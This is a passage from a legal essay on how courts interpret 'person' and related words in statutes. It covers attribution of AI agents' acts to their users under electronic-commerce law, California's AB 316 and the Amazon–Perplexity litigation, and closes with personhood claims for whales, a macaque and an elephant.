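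The last of these is the most contestable. Souter called the missing test a "pointed silence", since the problem was so obvious, and treated it as a sign that Congress was not thinking of organisations. But a legislature that relies on a general definition often doesn't work out how it applies to every entity on the list.

The U.S. Supreme Court split five to four. Justice Thomas, for the dissenters, read the statute as requiring an applicant to be able to sue, to be able to make an affidavit and to be short of money. An association could meet all three requirements, making the affidavit through an officer, as it does everything else. In his view, the rule about lawyers limited how much an association could gain from the statute but did not show that Congress had excluded it. He noted that Congress had applied the language of poverty to something other than human beings when it wrote of the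 world's "poorest countries". He accepted that context excludes organisations from statutes about marriage, disability or drunk driving, but he thought the majority here was relying on practical difficulties that were for Congress to weigh, and had allowed the exception "to devour the rule". Justice Kennedy added that a court may ask whether the broad definition is workable, but he thought it was workable here.

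The justices had divided in much the same way in *Beaston*, with Souter now on Justice Story's side and Thomas on Justice McKinley's.

Thomas also relied on *Wilson v. Omaha Tribe* (1979), which interpreted a law that put the burden of proof on a "white person" in land disputes with Native Americans. The Court had held that the law applied to corporations, although a corporation has no race. Thomas argued that if "white" did not limit "person" to human beings, "poverty" could not either. Souter replied that the 1979 decision rested on the law's purpose. Congress had wanted to protect Native American land from squatters, who could have escaped the law by incorporating. In *United States v. A & P Trucking Co.* (1958) the Court had similarly applied safety rules for truckers to partnerships, because a trucking business should not avoid criminal liability by choosing a different legal form. Refusing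 fee waivers to associations created no such loophole, and poor individuals could still get them.

The council might have won if Congress had written a test for when an organisation is unable to pay, or if excluding organisations would have defeated the statute's purpose. The inmates could still sue in their own names, but each one who wanted the waiver had to swear to his own poverty.

### A corporation that exercises religion

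Twenty-one years later, a corporation won under the same context clause. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 restricts the federal government's power to burden "a person's exercise of religion". Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops owned by a religious family, objected to regulations that required its employee health plan to cover certain contraceptives. The government argued that a for-profit company could not bring the claim.

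In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), Justice Alito, writing for the majority, started from the Dictionary Act's definition of "person" and found nothing in the context that indicated a different meaning. The government had conceded that a nonprofit corporation could be a "person" under the Act, and Alito saw no meaning of the word that covered some corporations but not others. He added that protecting the company's rights protected the people who owned and ran it.

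Relying on *Rowland*, Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that exercising religion is characteristic of natural persons. Only Justice Sotomayor joined that part of her opinion, while Justices Breyer and Kagan left the question open. Congress had an obvious reason to include some corporations in a law about religious freedom, because churches and religious charities often take corporate form. The *Rowland* majority saw no comparable reason to include organisations in a law about paupers. This difference explains the two decisions better than any idea that prayer is less distinctively human than poverty.

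### "Individual" and "personal"

The government would have had a much better argument against Hobby Lobby if Congress had protected an "individual's" exercise of religion. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) shows how much that word choice can matter. In 1995, Palestinian Authority intelligence officers arrested Azzam Rahim, an American citizen who was visiting the West Bank. According to his relatives, the officers tortured and killed him in a Jericho prison. The relatives sued the Palestinian Authority and the Palestine Liberation Organization under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which makes "an individual" liable for torture or killing under the authority of a foreign nation.

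The Act did not define "individual". Justice Sotomayor looked to dictionaries and everyday speech, in which the word means a human being. The Dictionary Act supported her reading because it defines "person" to include various organisations "as well as individuals", which distinguishes individuals from organisations. The sentence creating liability also used "individual" five times, once for the torturer and four times for the victim. Only a human being can be a victim of torture, and courts are especially reluctant to give one word two meanings within a sentence. The same sentence let "any person" with a wrongful-death claim sue over a killing, so Congress had used the broader word when it wanted the broader meaning.

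The relatives pointed to dictionary entries in which "individual" can mean any single thing. They also argued that the Court's reading would make the Act ineffective, since victims may know which organisation held them without learning the guards' names. The Court heard that only two plaintiffs had ever recovered money from a natural person under the Act, one of them after the defendant won a state lottery. Sotomayor acknowledged the problem but replied that Congress had chosen the limit.

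The drafting history supported the same reading. An earlier version of the bill had made a "person" liable, and a House committee changed the word so that the bill would apply "to individuals and not to corporations". Justice Breyer relied on this history in a separate opinion, because he thought the word "individual" was too flexible to decide the case alone. Sotomayor treated the history only as confirmation, and Justice Scalia did not join that part of her opinion.

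A court can still depart from the ordinary meaning of "individual." Sotomayor noted that Congress could define the word to include companies, as it does in one part of the tax code. A court could also read it broadly to avoid an absurd result, as the Court had done in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). The relatives could show neither such a definition nor an absurd result.

The Court had used the same method a year earlier in *FCC v. AT&T*. Someone had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, for records that included material about AT&T. The agency withheld some as confidential business information and others to protect the privacy of people named in them, according to Faegre Drinker (2011). But it decided that AT&T itself had no "personal privacy" to protect. The company's strongest argument, the New York Times reported, was that the Freedom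 of Information Act defines "person" to include corporations, so "personal" must include them too. A federal appeals court agreed with AT&T.

The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none (SCOTUSblog, *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc*). Chief Justice Roberts accepted that adjectives usually take their meaning from the related noun but gave exceptions, including "corny", which has little to do with corn, and "crabbed", which can describe handwriting (Courthouse News). In ordinary speech "personal" refers to individuals. Roberts added that the full phrase "personal privacy" suggests something "evocative of human concerns", which people do not usually associate with AT&T (Raw Story, 2011).

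The rest of the Act supported him, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains. Another exemption used the same language about privacy to protect individuals' personnel and medical files. The exemption for trade secrets used the defined noun "person" and protected companies. AT&T would have had a stronger case if Congress had written "the privacy of any person", because the definition applied to the noun but not to other words built from it.

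### A federal agency challenges a patent

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service* (2019) is the closest of these cases to a dispute over public records or public comments, because it concerned the right to participate in a government process. Since 2011, federal law has let "a person" other than a patent's owner ask the Patent Office to review the patent and cancel it. The challenger can present evidence, request a hearing and appeal if it loses. The Court had to decide who could request such a review.

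Return Mail owned a patent on a method for handling undeliverable mail. It accused the Postal Service of copying the method and later sued for compensation. While the suit was pending, the Postal Service petitioned for one of the new reviews, and the Patent Office's board cancelled the relevant parts of the patent. Return Mail objected that a federal agency was not a "person" and so was not entitled to petition.

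The patent statutes do not define "person". Justice Sotomayor, writing for six justices, began with a long-standing presumption that the word does not include the government. She found support in the Dictionary Act, whose list of persons leaves out the federal government, though the omission does not settle the matter because the list begins with "include". A litigant could overcome the presumption, as SCOTUSblog explains, but the Postal Service needed affirmative evidence that Congress had meant to include agencies.

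The agency first argued that the presumption should matter less when the government wanted a benefit, because courts used it to protect the government from being sued. Sotomayor answered that the Court had applied the presumption to benefits before. In 1941, for example, the Court held that the United States was not a "person" who could sue for triple damages under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies.

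The Postal Service then pointed to provisions of the patent laws in which "person" plainly included the government. Sotomayor counted at least 18 uses of the word and found that some included the government, some excluded it and some could be read either way. The presumption that a word keeps one meaning throughout a statute was strong in *Mohamad*, where the uses were in a single sentence, but it helped little across patent laws that used the word so inconsistently.

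The agency also pointed out that the government had been able to obtain patents since 1883. Sotomayor replied that this did not show it could challenge other people's patents. A 1981 Patent Office manual said that agencies could request an older kind of reexamination, but in that procedure the challenger takes no part after making the request. Congress might reasonably have let agencies use it while keeping them out of contested hearings.

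The Postal Service's last argument was that, because a patent owner could sue it like any other alleged infringer, it should in fairness have the same means of defence. Sotomayor answered that agencies face smaller risks. A patent owner can get only reasonable compensation from the federal government, while a private infringer may face a jury and a court order to stop. She added that it would be awkward to make a citizen defend a patent against one federal agency in a proceeding run by another.

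Justice Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Kagan. According to Donner's *Supreme Court*, Breyer thought Congress's intention was clear. The fairness argument had some force, since the majority offered only a reason Congress might have had for treating agencies differently, but under the presumption that was enough. The Postal Service would have won if Congress had added "including a federal agency", and it might have won if the patent statutes had consistently used "person" to include the government.

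Although the agency no longer counted as a "person", it could still defend itself in court by arguing that the patent was invalid. It would need stronger proof there than before the board.

### A checklist for reading "person"

No court applies a single fixed test, and judges disagree about how much weight to give each factor. Their opinions can still be organized into six questions, which a court could ask in this order.

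1. Which definition applies, and is its list closed or open? A definition in the Act itself comes before one in a general interpretation statute. If there is neither, the court starts with ordinary meaning.

2. Is there a context clause, and how strong a reason does it demand? Souter's reading of "indicates" gives a court considerable freedom. The clause in California's chapter on administrative hearings uses "requires", which should be harder to satisfy, although it also lets a court consider the "subject matter" as well as the context.

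3. What do the neighbouring words suggest? A contrast with "individual" or "male" implies that "person" is the wider term. Other uses of "person" in the same law can help, if the drafters used it consistently.

4. Does the provision presuppose human traits? The party may lack a trait, such as the ability to swear an oath, but be able to act through someone who has it. The court then has to decide whether that is good enough. It can also ask whether the provision still works without the trait, as the lottery Acts did in the Australian case.

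5. Does a presumption favour one side? In *Edwards* those who wanted to exclude women had to justify it, while in *Return Mail* the agency had to justify being included. When the other evidence is balanced, the side with this burden loses.

6. Would the narrower reading defeat the law's purpose? This argument is strongest when people could escape a duty by changing their legal form, as the squatters could have done by incorporating. It is weaker when the text is clear. Rahim's relatives had a serious argument from purpose and lost without a single dissent.

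## Treating the machine's act as the user's, 1996 to 2026

A court can skip most of those questions if it attributes what a machine does to somebody who is plainly a person. Trade lawyers have relied on attribution since the 1990s. When a company's computer orders more stock, the order counts as the company's, so the seller knows whom to bill and nobody has to decide whether the computer is a person. This works well for contracts, because somebody nearly always set the machine up to buy or sell. Attribution is harder to apply to prohibitions, particularly when nobody wanted what the machine did.

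### Orders that no human has read

By the mid-1990s computers were placing orders with other computers, and lawyers worried that there might be no contract if no human had read the offer or acceptance. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model statutes for countries to adopt, addressed this in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. Under article 13, a message counts as the sender's if it came from a system that the sender, or someone acting for the sender, had programmed to operate automatically. The official guide warns against reading the law as giving a computer rights and obligations of its own. According to the UN Information Service (2024), over a hundred jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce.

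Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which the Uniform Law Commission, a body that drafts laws for the states, completed in 1999. The act covers any "electronic agent", meaning a program or other automated means that somebody uses to start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual". An AI shopping agent easily fits this definition, though the drafters mostly had much simpler programs in mind.

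Section 14 of the Act lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. According to an official comment, the intention that a contract requires comes from the programming and use of the machine. Section 9 makes an electronic record attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". The comment gives the example of a business that programs its computer to order goods when stock runs low. If the computer sends out a purchase order in the business's name, the order is the business's act, just as a paper one would have been. Anyone who wants to enforce such an order still has to prove whose it was, for instance by showing that it came from a password-protected account.

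The Act defines "person" separately, with a list that ends in "any other legal or commercial entity". An AI agent could hardly qualify under that phrase, because the Act distinguishes the electronic agent from the person who uses it. The drafters foresaw machines that would learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They suggested in a comment that courts could then interpret "electronic agent" to account for the new abilities, but they did not suggest including the machine in the definition of "person".

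Congress passed its own statute, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. It bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents helped form it, as long as the agents' actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN has no rule for deciding when that condition is met, so a court must find one in state law.

### Why a program is not an agent in law

The name "electronic agent" is unfortunate, because to a lawyer an agent is a person. American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It describes agency as a relationship between two persons who agree that one, the agent, will act for the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. A program is not a legal person, so it can't be a principal or an agent. The Restatement calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who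 use them", and says that a malfunction nobody anticipated has the same legal consequences as any other tool's malfunction.

The difference matters when an order exceeds the user's instructions. Suppose the resident who wanted the towing contracts tells a human assistant to spend no more than $50, and the assistant agrees to pay a shop $500. She can argue that the assistant had no authority to do so, and she will usually win unless she led the shop to believe otherwise. If an AI agent makes the same agreement against the same instruction, it has no legal authority to exceed, and the shop can argue that she simply used a tool to place an order. She also couldn't claim compensation from the program, as she could from an assistant who disobeyed her.

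The Restatement leaves room for programs to become agents later, since its remark about instrumentalities begins with "At present". If a legislature made programs legal persons, they could become agents without any change to agency law.

### An AI agent buys the wrong cartridge

In July 2024, UNCITRAL adopted a newer text with AI in mind, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it. It applies to computer systems that can act without human review, whether or not their behaviour is predictable from their programming. The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's acts. If they have not, article 7 attributes an act to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to refuse attribution.

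Suppose the resident wants to print the contracts she has received. She tells her AI agent to order a black toner cartridge for her printer. The agent buys one for $80 from an online shop with an automated checkout. The cartridge fits a different model, and she finds out only when she opens the parcel.

In an American state that has adopted the uniform Act, she probably has a contract. Two electronic agents made it, and she had set hers to buy toner with her payment details. The Act has an exception for an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it, such as a shopper who types 11 for 1. That exception doesn't fit her case well, because her own agent made the mistake. That leaves her with the general law of mistake, which rarely helps a buyer if the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. In practice she will rely on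 the shop's returns policy. She might also have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, depending on the terms she accepted.

The 2024 model law would produce the same result for a single cartridge, but perhaps not for 400. Under article 8, the shop can't rely on an order if the resident could not reasonably have expected her agent to place it and the shop knew or should have known that she didn't expect it. She could not reasonably have expected a request for one cartridge to produce 400, and a shop that sees a first-time customer order 400 to a small flat ought to suspect a mistake. If the agent had bought them from a wholesaler that ships such quantities every day, the wholesaler might have had no reason to suspect one, and she would have to pay even though the order surprised her just as much.

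This rule puts part of the risk of odd behaviour on the other party, but only when that party could have noticed it. That is fair to sellers but could be hard on users, who are bound by mistakes that are difficult to spot. Under Article 10, if the shop used its automated system to break a consumer protection law, it could not escape the consequences merely because the system had done it.

What a party "knew" is less obvious when machines acted on both sides. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). During a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that they resulted from a mistake. The majority reasoned that the programs had only followed their instructions, so it looked at what the programmer had known or believed. It found that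 the programmer had not known that anyone would be trading by mistake, and it held the exchange liable for cancelling. This method suits programs that follow fixed rules, but it is less useful for an AI agent that picks a product by its own reasoning, since no programmer considered that choice and the user may not have been aware of it. Article 8's test is easier to apply because a court can judge what a user could reasonably have expected without establishing what anyone knew or believed about each decision.

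However, the model law does not define "the person who uses the system". If a company runs the agent on its own computers and the resident only types a request, both could be said to use it. Businesses can settle this in advance by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute that build on the model law (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026).

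### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested going further. It passed a resolution on robotics, drafted by the Luxembourg politician Mady Delvaux, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to consider several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, "in the long run", a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Those robots would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

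The Parliament worried that a victim might be unable to show which human was to blame for a robot's own decision. An electronic person would give the victim somebody to sue, much as a customer can sue a company without identifying the employee at fault. Mejia (2025) makes a similar argument about AI in general in *Persona Ex Machina*. She argues that the more independent machines become, the less their actions can be imputed to their owners and users, and that ordinary liability rules don't apply to them because they are not persons.

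More than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields objected in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. A robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, while companies and trusts have human beings who run them. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in 2017 that people could use robots as shields against liability, since a victim gains little by winning a case against a defendant with no money.

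The law can require insurance without creating a new person, as it already does for cars. Supporters could argue that an electronic person would have to carry insurance, but the victim's protection would then come from the insurance rather than from the personhood. A company is useful as a defendant because it owns things and has people who decide how to run it. An electronic person would have only what someone else chose or was forced to give it, and the law could make them liable directly.

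The Commission never proposed the new status. An expert group it set up concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons or bodies could and should answer for the harm. The European Parliament itself said in October 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality. In 2024 the EU revised its law on defective products to cover software, which puts the cost of a defect on the manufacturer. *Tool or Colleague*, an essay opposing legal personality for AI, acknowledges that the idea still has defenders.

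Mejia's worry is partly right, because a machine's independence weakens the usual justification for attributing its acts to the user, which is that the user chose what happened or could have prevented it. But a legislature can still attribute an act to a user however independent the machine was, as article 7 of the 2024 model law would do.

### California removes an excuse

A company can also try to escape liability by blaming the machine without seeking legal personhood for it. Air Canada did so after its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could book first and apply for a bereavement discount later. This was wrong, and the airline refused the discount. It argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024, writing that it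 made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

California's AB 316 bars that kind of argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with it, but wanted to bar it before anyone did (*AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). The bill passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and became law in October 2025.

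Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code applies when someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section expressly preserves any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or about whether the harm was foreseeable. A defendant may also present evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault.

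Those exceptions addressed an objection from the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. Both groups feared that courts would read the original bill as barring all evidence about how an AI system behaved. In September 2025 the Senate amended the bill to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *AB 316* (2025).

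Suppose the resident's AI agent sends a customer list from her small business to a stranger, and one of the customers sues her for negligence. She can't defend herself by saying the agent did it on its own. She can still argue that a careful user could not have foreseen it, that the customer's loss had another cause, or that the agent's developer was mostly to blame. To show the act was unforeseeable, she may well describe how independently the agent behaved. Much of the evidence for the barred defence can therefore support a permitted one, though she must now use it to show that she took reasonable care.

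A defendant might argue that the AI system is an "entity" under the exception for the fault of "any other person or entity", and so should bear a share of the blame. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would restore the defence that the section bars.

The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. In a negligence claim, the customer would have to show that the resident, the developer or both were careless.

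### "No person shall", when no person chose to

AB 316 helps least with prohibitions. California's ban on unlicensed legal practice begins "No person shall practice law" and exempts active members of the State Bar. Violating it is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail.

Courts have applied such bans to software by attributing what the program did to the company selling it. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court considered a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. The program determined where to put a customer's information, selected which property the customer could try to keep and supplied the legal citations. The court held that the company behind the website had practised law without a licence. It was easy to attribute the program's acts to the company because the company had designed the program to do these things and had advertised its legal expertise.

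In Texas, a federal judge reached a similar conclusion in 1999 about a program that helped people write their own wills and contracts. The state's legislature quickly changed the law so that selling such software is not practising law if the product carries a clear statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer. The change redefined the prohibited conduct without altering the meaning of "person".

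A general-purpose AI agent can do what such a rule forbids without anyone designing it to or asking it to. Suppose the resident lets her agent answer routine messages, and a neighbour writes that the same towing company has taken his van. The agent tells him that he has a good claim, drafts a demand citing several statutes and sends it to the company for him. A human who did this without a licence could face penalties. The ban doesn't apply to the agent because it is not a "person", much as the Pharmacy Act's ban did not apply to companies.

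Even if a prosecutor could attribute the act to the resident, a crime in California generally also requires intent or criminal negligence, and she had never seen the neighbour's message. The company that supplied the agent is a more promising defendant, but its staff had built a general assistant and may have tried to stop it giving legal advice. A conviction seems unlikely unless one of them had been reckless about the risk, or close to it.

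Courts usually convict a company by attributing to it the act and state of mind of an employee or other agent. That doesn't help much here either, because an AI agent is not an agent in that sense, and the law doesn't recognise it as having a state of mind to attribute. AB 316 can't supply the missing intent, because it only removes a defence from lawsuits over harm. If the neighbour lost money because the advice was bad, he could sue the supplier for negligence, and the supplier could not blame the agent. But if the advice was good, he has no loss to sue over, and the ban has still failed to stop unlicensed legal practice.

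Legislators can reduce the problem by attaching the duty to something a human being or company decides. They could forbid anyone to deploy an AI agent without reasonable precautions to stop it from giving legal advice, or they could make the supplier liable regardless of its precautions. The stricter rule would be easier to enforce, but it would also punish careful suppliers.

### Amazon and Perplexity

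In the best-known lawsuit over a shopping agent, the two sides disagreed about which person had acted. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop in a user's Amazon account. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Perplexity refused, and Amazon sued in November.

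Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. The federal Act covers anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. A private plaintiff must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The Assistant's users had allowed it to enter their accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to keep out.

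An earlier case supported Amazon's position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept using Facebook through its customers' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that decision and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that she did not consider the users' permission enough. About a week later, two appeal judges suspended the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

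On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set the order aside, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Judge Milan Smith described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). He supported this with a dictionary and a federal definition of "whoever" that "include[s]" individuals, corporations and other associations.

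That definition comes from the federal chapter on firearms and closely resembles the one in the Dictionary Act. The hacking law also has its own definition of "person", whose list ends in "legal or other entity", and anyone arguing that an AI agent is a person would start there. The argument would probably fail, as would one based on California's catch-all phrases. But because the court treated the question briefly, a later litigant would have more room to argue than the quotation suggests.

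The finding that the Assistant is not a person does not decide the case, because Perplexity is a corporation and so plainly a "whoever". The court still had to decide whether the company or the user had entered Amazon's computers, and it did so by looking at how the system worked. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The user's own computer then contacts Amazon. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers.

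Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains how this let the court distinguish *Power Ventures*. The judges in that case had focused on authorization and largely assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook. Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The hacking law carries criminal penalties, and he was concerned that Amazon's reading could make criminals of people who merely used an AI browser.

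The California claim was harder to dismiss because that state's law also covers a person who causes access. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court accepted that the state law might define access more broadly but held that the two claims "rise and fall together". Perplexity's servers send the browser its next instructions, so they arguably help cause the access even though the user started it. The court's answer is reasonable for a simple purchase that the user requested, but it would be less convincing if the agent had opened parts of the account that the user never mentioned.

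On the court's analysis, the user is the one entering the account, so the agent needs no permission of its own. The court did not hold that a user's permission carries over to the agent, and it left open whether that permission would protect the company behind an agent if the company itself enters a website's computers. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that the judges never decided whether Perplexity had been authorized. For now, *Power Ventures* suggests that a company can't rely on its users' permission once the website has told it to stop. A court could therefore treat an agent that contacts the shop from its maker's servers differently from one that runs in the user's browser, even if both buy the same cartridge.

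The ruling was also provisional. The court decided whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence available early in the case, and expressly left open claims in other areas of law. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

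If a records office reasoned the same way, it would treat the resident as the one who asked for the towing contracts. SB 1159's savings clause for a human being's own use of AI also suggests this reading. But the agent's mistakes would then be attributed to her too. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asked whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves. He also thought that courts would have to examine closely how much each company helps its users, since at some undefined point the company becomes the one who acts.

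Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended so heavily on what those servers did that new evidence about them could change the outcome. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, an AI agent made by Meta. Users who sent Muse to Amazon's shop saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

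## Animals and AI systems ask to be counted, 2004 to 2026

Neither side in the Amazon dispute wanted the Assistant to be a person. Other litigants have asked a court or a patent office to recognise an animal or an AI system as the holder of a legal right. Almost all of them lost, whether the legal term was "person", "individual", "author" or "inventor". The judges gave several reasons, only some of which apply to an AI agent that requests public records.

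### Whales and a monkey in federal court

In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a self-appointed lawyer sued the President in the name of all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins. The US Navy had developed a powerful sonar to find quiet submarines, and the suit alleged that it injured the animals and disrupted their feeding and mating. The lawyer sought a court order banning the sonar's wartime use until the government completed the reviews that three environmental statutes allegedly required.

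Judge William Fletcher, writing for the Ninth Circuit, held that the Constitution did not prevent animals from suing. Federal courts can hear only real "cases" and "controversies", but he saw no reason why Congress could not authorise a suit in an animal's name, as it can for a corporation, a ship or an infant. However, Congress had not authorised one.

The lawyer's strongest support was the Endangered Species Act, which lets "any person" sue to enforce it. Its definition of "person" lists individuals, businesses and public bodies and ends with "any other entity subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Read alone, that phrase might cover a whale in American waters. But Fletcher read it in the context of the whole Act, which lets persons sue to protect animals, and found no hint that an endangered animal could also be a person. California's phrase "any other entity whatsoever" would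 be harder to limit this way, because nothing in a fee statute gives software a separate role.

The lawyer also argued that the cetaceans were an "association", which the Administrative Procedure Act includes in its definition of "person". Fletcher found no evidence of a formal association and cited a dictionary that defines the word as a gathering of people. In an earlier opinion, the Ninth Circuit had written that an endangered Hawaiian bird "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". Fletcher dismissed this as a rhetorical flourish. Conservation groups had sued alongside the bird, and nobody had asked the court to decide whether the bird could be a plaintiff.

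Fletcher took his test from a 1993 case about a dolphin. If Congress and the President wanted animals to be able to sue, they "could, and should, have said so plainly". Like the presumption in *Return Mail*, the test sets a default for unclear statutes, so a statute that doesn't mention animals gives them no right to sue.

In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit applied the test to a monkey. In 2011 the wildlife photographer David Slater left his camera unattended in an Indonesian reserve, where a crested macaque named Naruto allegedly took several pictures of himself. Slater published them in a book. The animal rights organisation People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued him for infringing Naruto's copyright, claiming to be Naruto's "next friend", the legal term for someone who brings a case for a child or another party who can't.

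Judge Bea, writing for the majority, ruled against Naruto because the Copyright Act does not expressly let animals sue. He found support in the Act's inheritance provisions, which mention an author's widow, widower and children, "whether legitimate or not". PETA pointed out that the Act does not expressly authorise corporations to sue either. Bea answered in a footnote that the Supreme Court had already recognised corporations as persons for such purposes, and that humans form and own them.

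Humans make and own AI systems too, so the second half of that answer would not exclude them. A better distinction is that people act together through a company. When the records-search company asks for the towing contracts, its owners and staff are pursuing their own purpose through it. People may also use an AI agent for their purposes, but using it doesn't make them its members.

The judges were also troubled by PETA's role. PETA had no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal. After the oral argument went badly, it settled with Slater, who agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities protecting macaques' habitat. PETA then asked the court to dismiss the appeal, although Naruto was "not a party to the settlement". The court refused and wrote that PETA seemed to be using Naruto as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals". Judge N.R. Smith, who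 thought the court had no power to hear the case, asked who may speak for an animal and whether an animal that owns property also has duties.

Smith's first question would be at least as hard to answer about an AI agent. PETA could speak for Naruto but could not change what he wanted. A company that runs an AI agent can change the agent's instructions, so it could write a preference into them and then go to court to defend that preference.

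### An elephant at the Bronx Zoo

Courts examined non-human personhood most closely in a case about habeas corpus, a centuries-old court order for testing whether a detention is lawful. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a charity, sought the order for Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 45 years, so that she could move to a sanctuary. New York's statute on habeas corpus procedure refers to a "person illegally imprisoned". But in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), the majority and dissent in the New York Court of Appeals agreed that the right comes from the common law and that the legislature can't cut it back. The judges were therefore unusually free to decide who could have it.

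The judges ruled against Happy five to two. Chief Judge DiFiore, writing for the majority, accepted that elephants are intelligent but thought this irrelevant, because the order protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights". She added that legal persons can usually bear duties as well as rights. Corporations accept duties in exchange for their rights, but nobody can hold an elephant to a legal obligation. She also feared an "enormous destabilizing impact" on farming, medical research and pet ownership, and thought the legislature should decide such matters.

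Judge Wilson replied in dissent that the court should ask whether the law should give Happy this one right, considering what she could suffer, and that whether she was a "person" was irrelevant. He argued that infants and some profoundly disabled adults have rights though they can't bear duties, and that laws against cruelty already give rights to animals. He also relied on the history of habeas corpus. An English court used it in 1772 to free James Sommersett, an enslaved man whose owner was shipping him to Jamaica for sale, and other courts used it for wives and children who had little legal standing of their own. Judge Rivera, the other dissenter, called the majority's reasoning circular because it gave humans the right for being human without explaining why being human should matter.

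The dissenters had the better argument about duties. A rule that only those who can bear duties may hold rights would exclude infants, and the majority did not explain why being human exempts them. The majority had the better practical argument, because Wilson proposed weighing the harm of Happy's confinement to her against its value to the zoo and the public, and judges would have had to do the same for other species with little to guide them.

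Neither dissent helps an AI agent much. Both depend on evidence that Happy had interests of her own, including reports that she recognised herself in a mirror and affidavits from scientists who had studied elephants for decades. Anyone seeking the same treatment for the agent that requested the towing contracts would have to show that the agent had an interest in the contracts separate from the resident's.

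### A river with two human representatives

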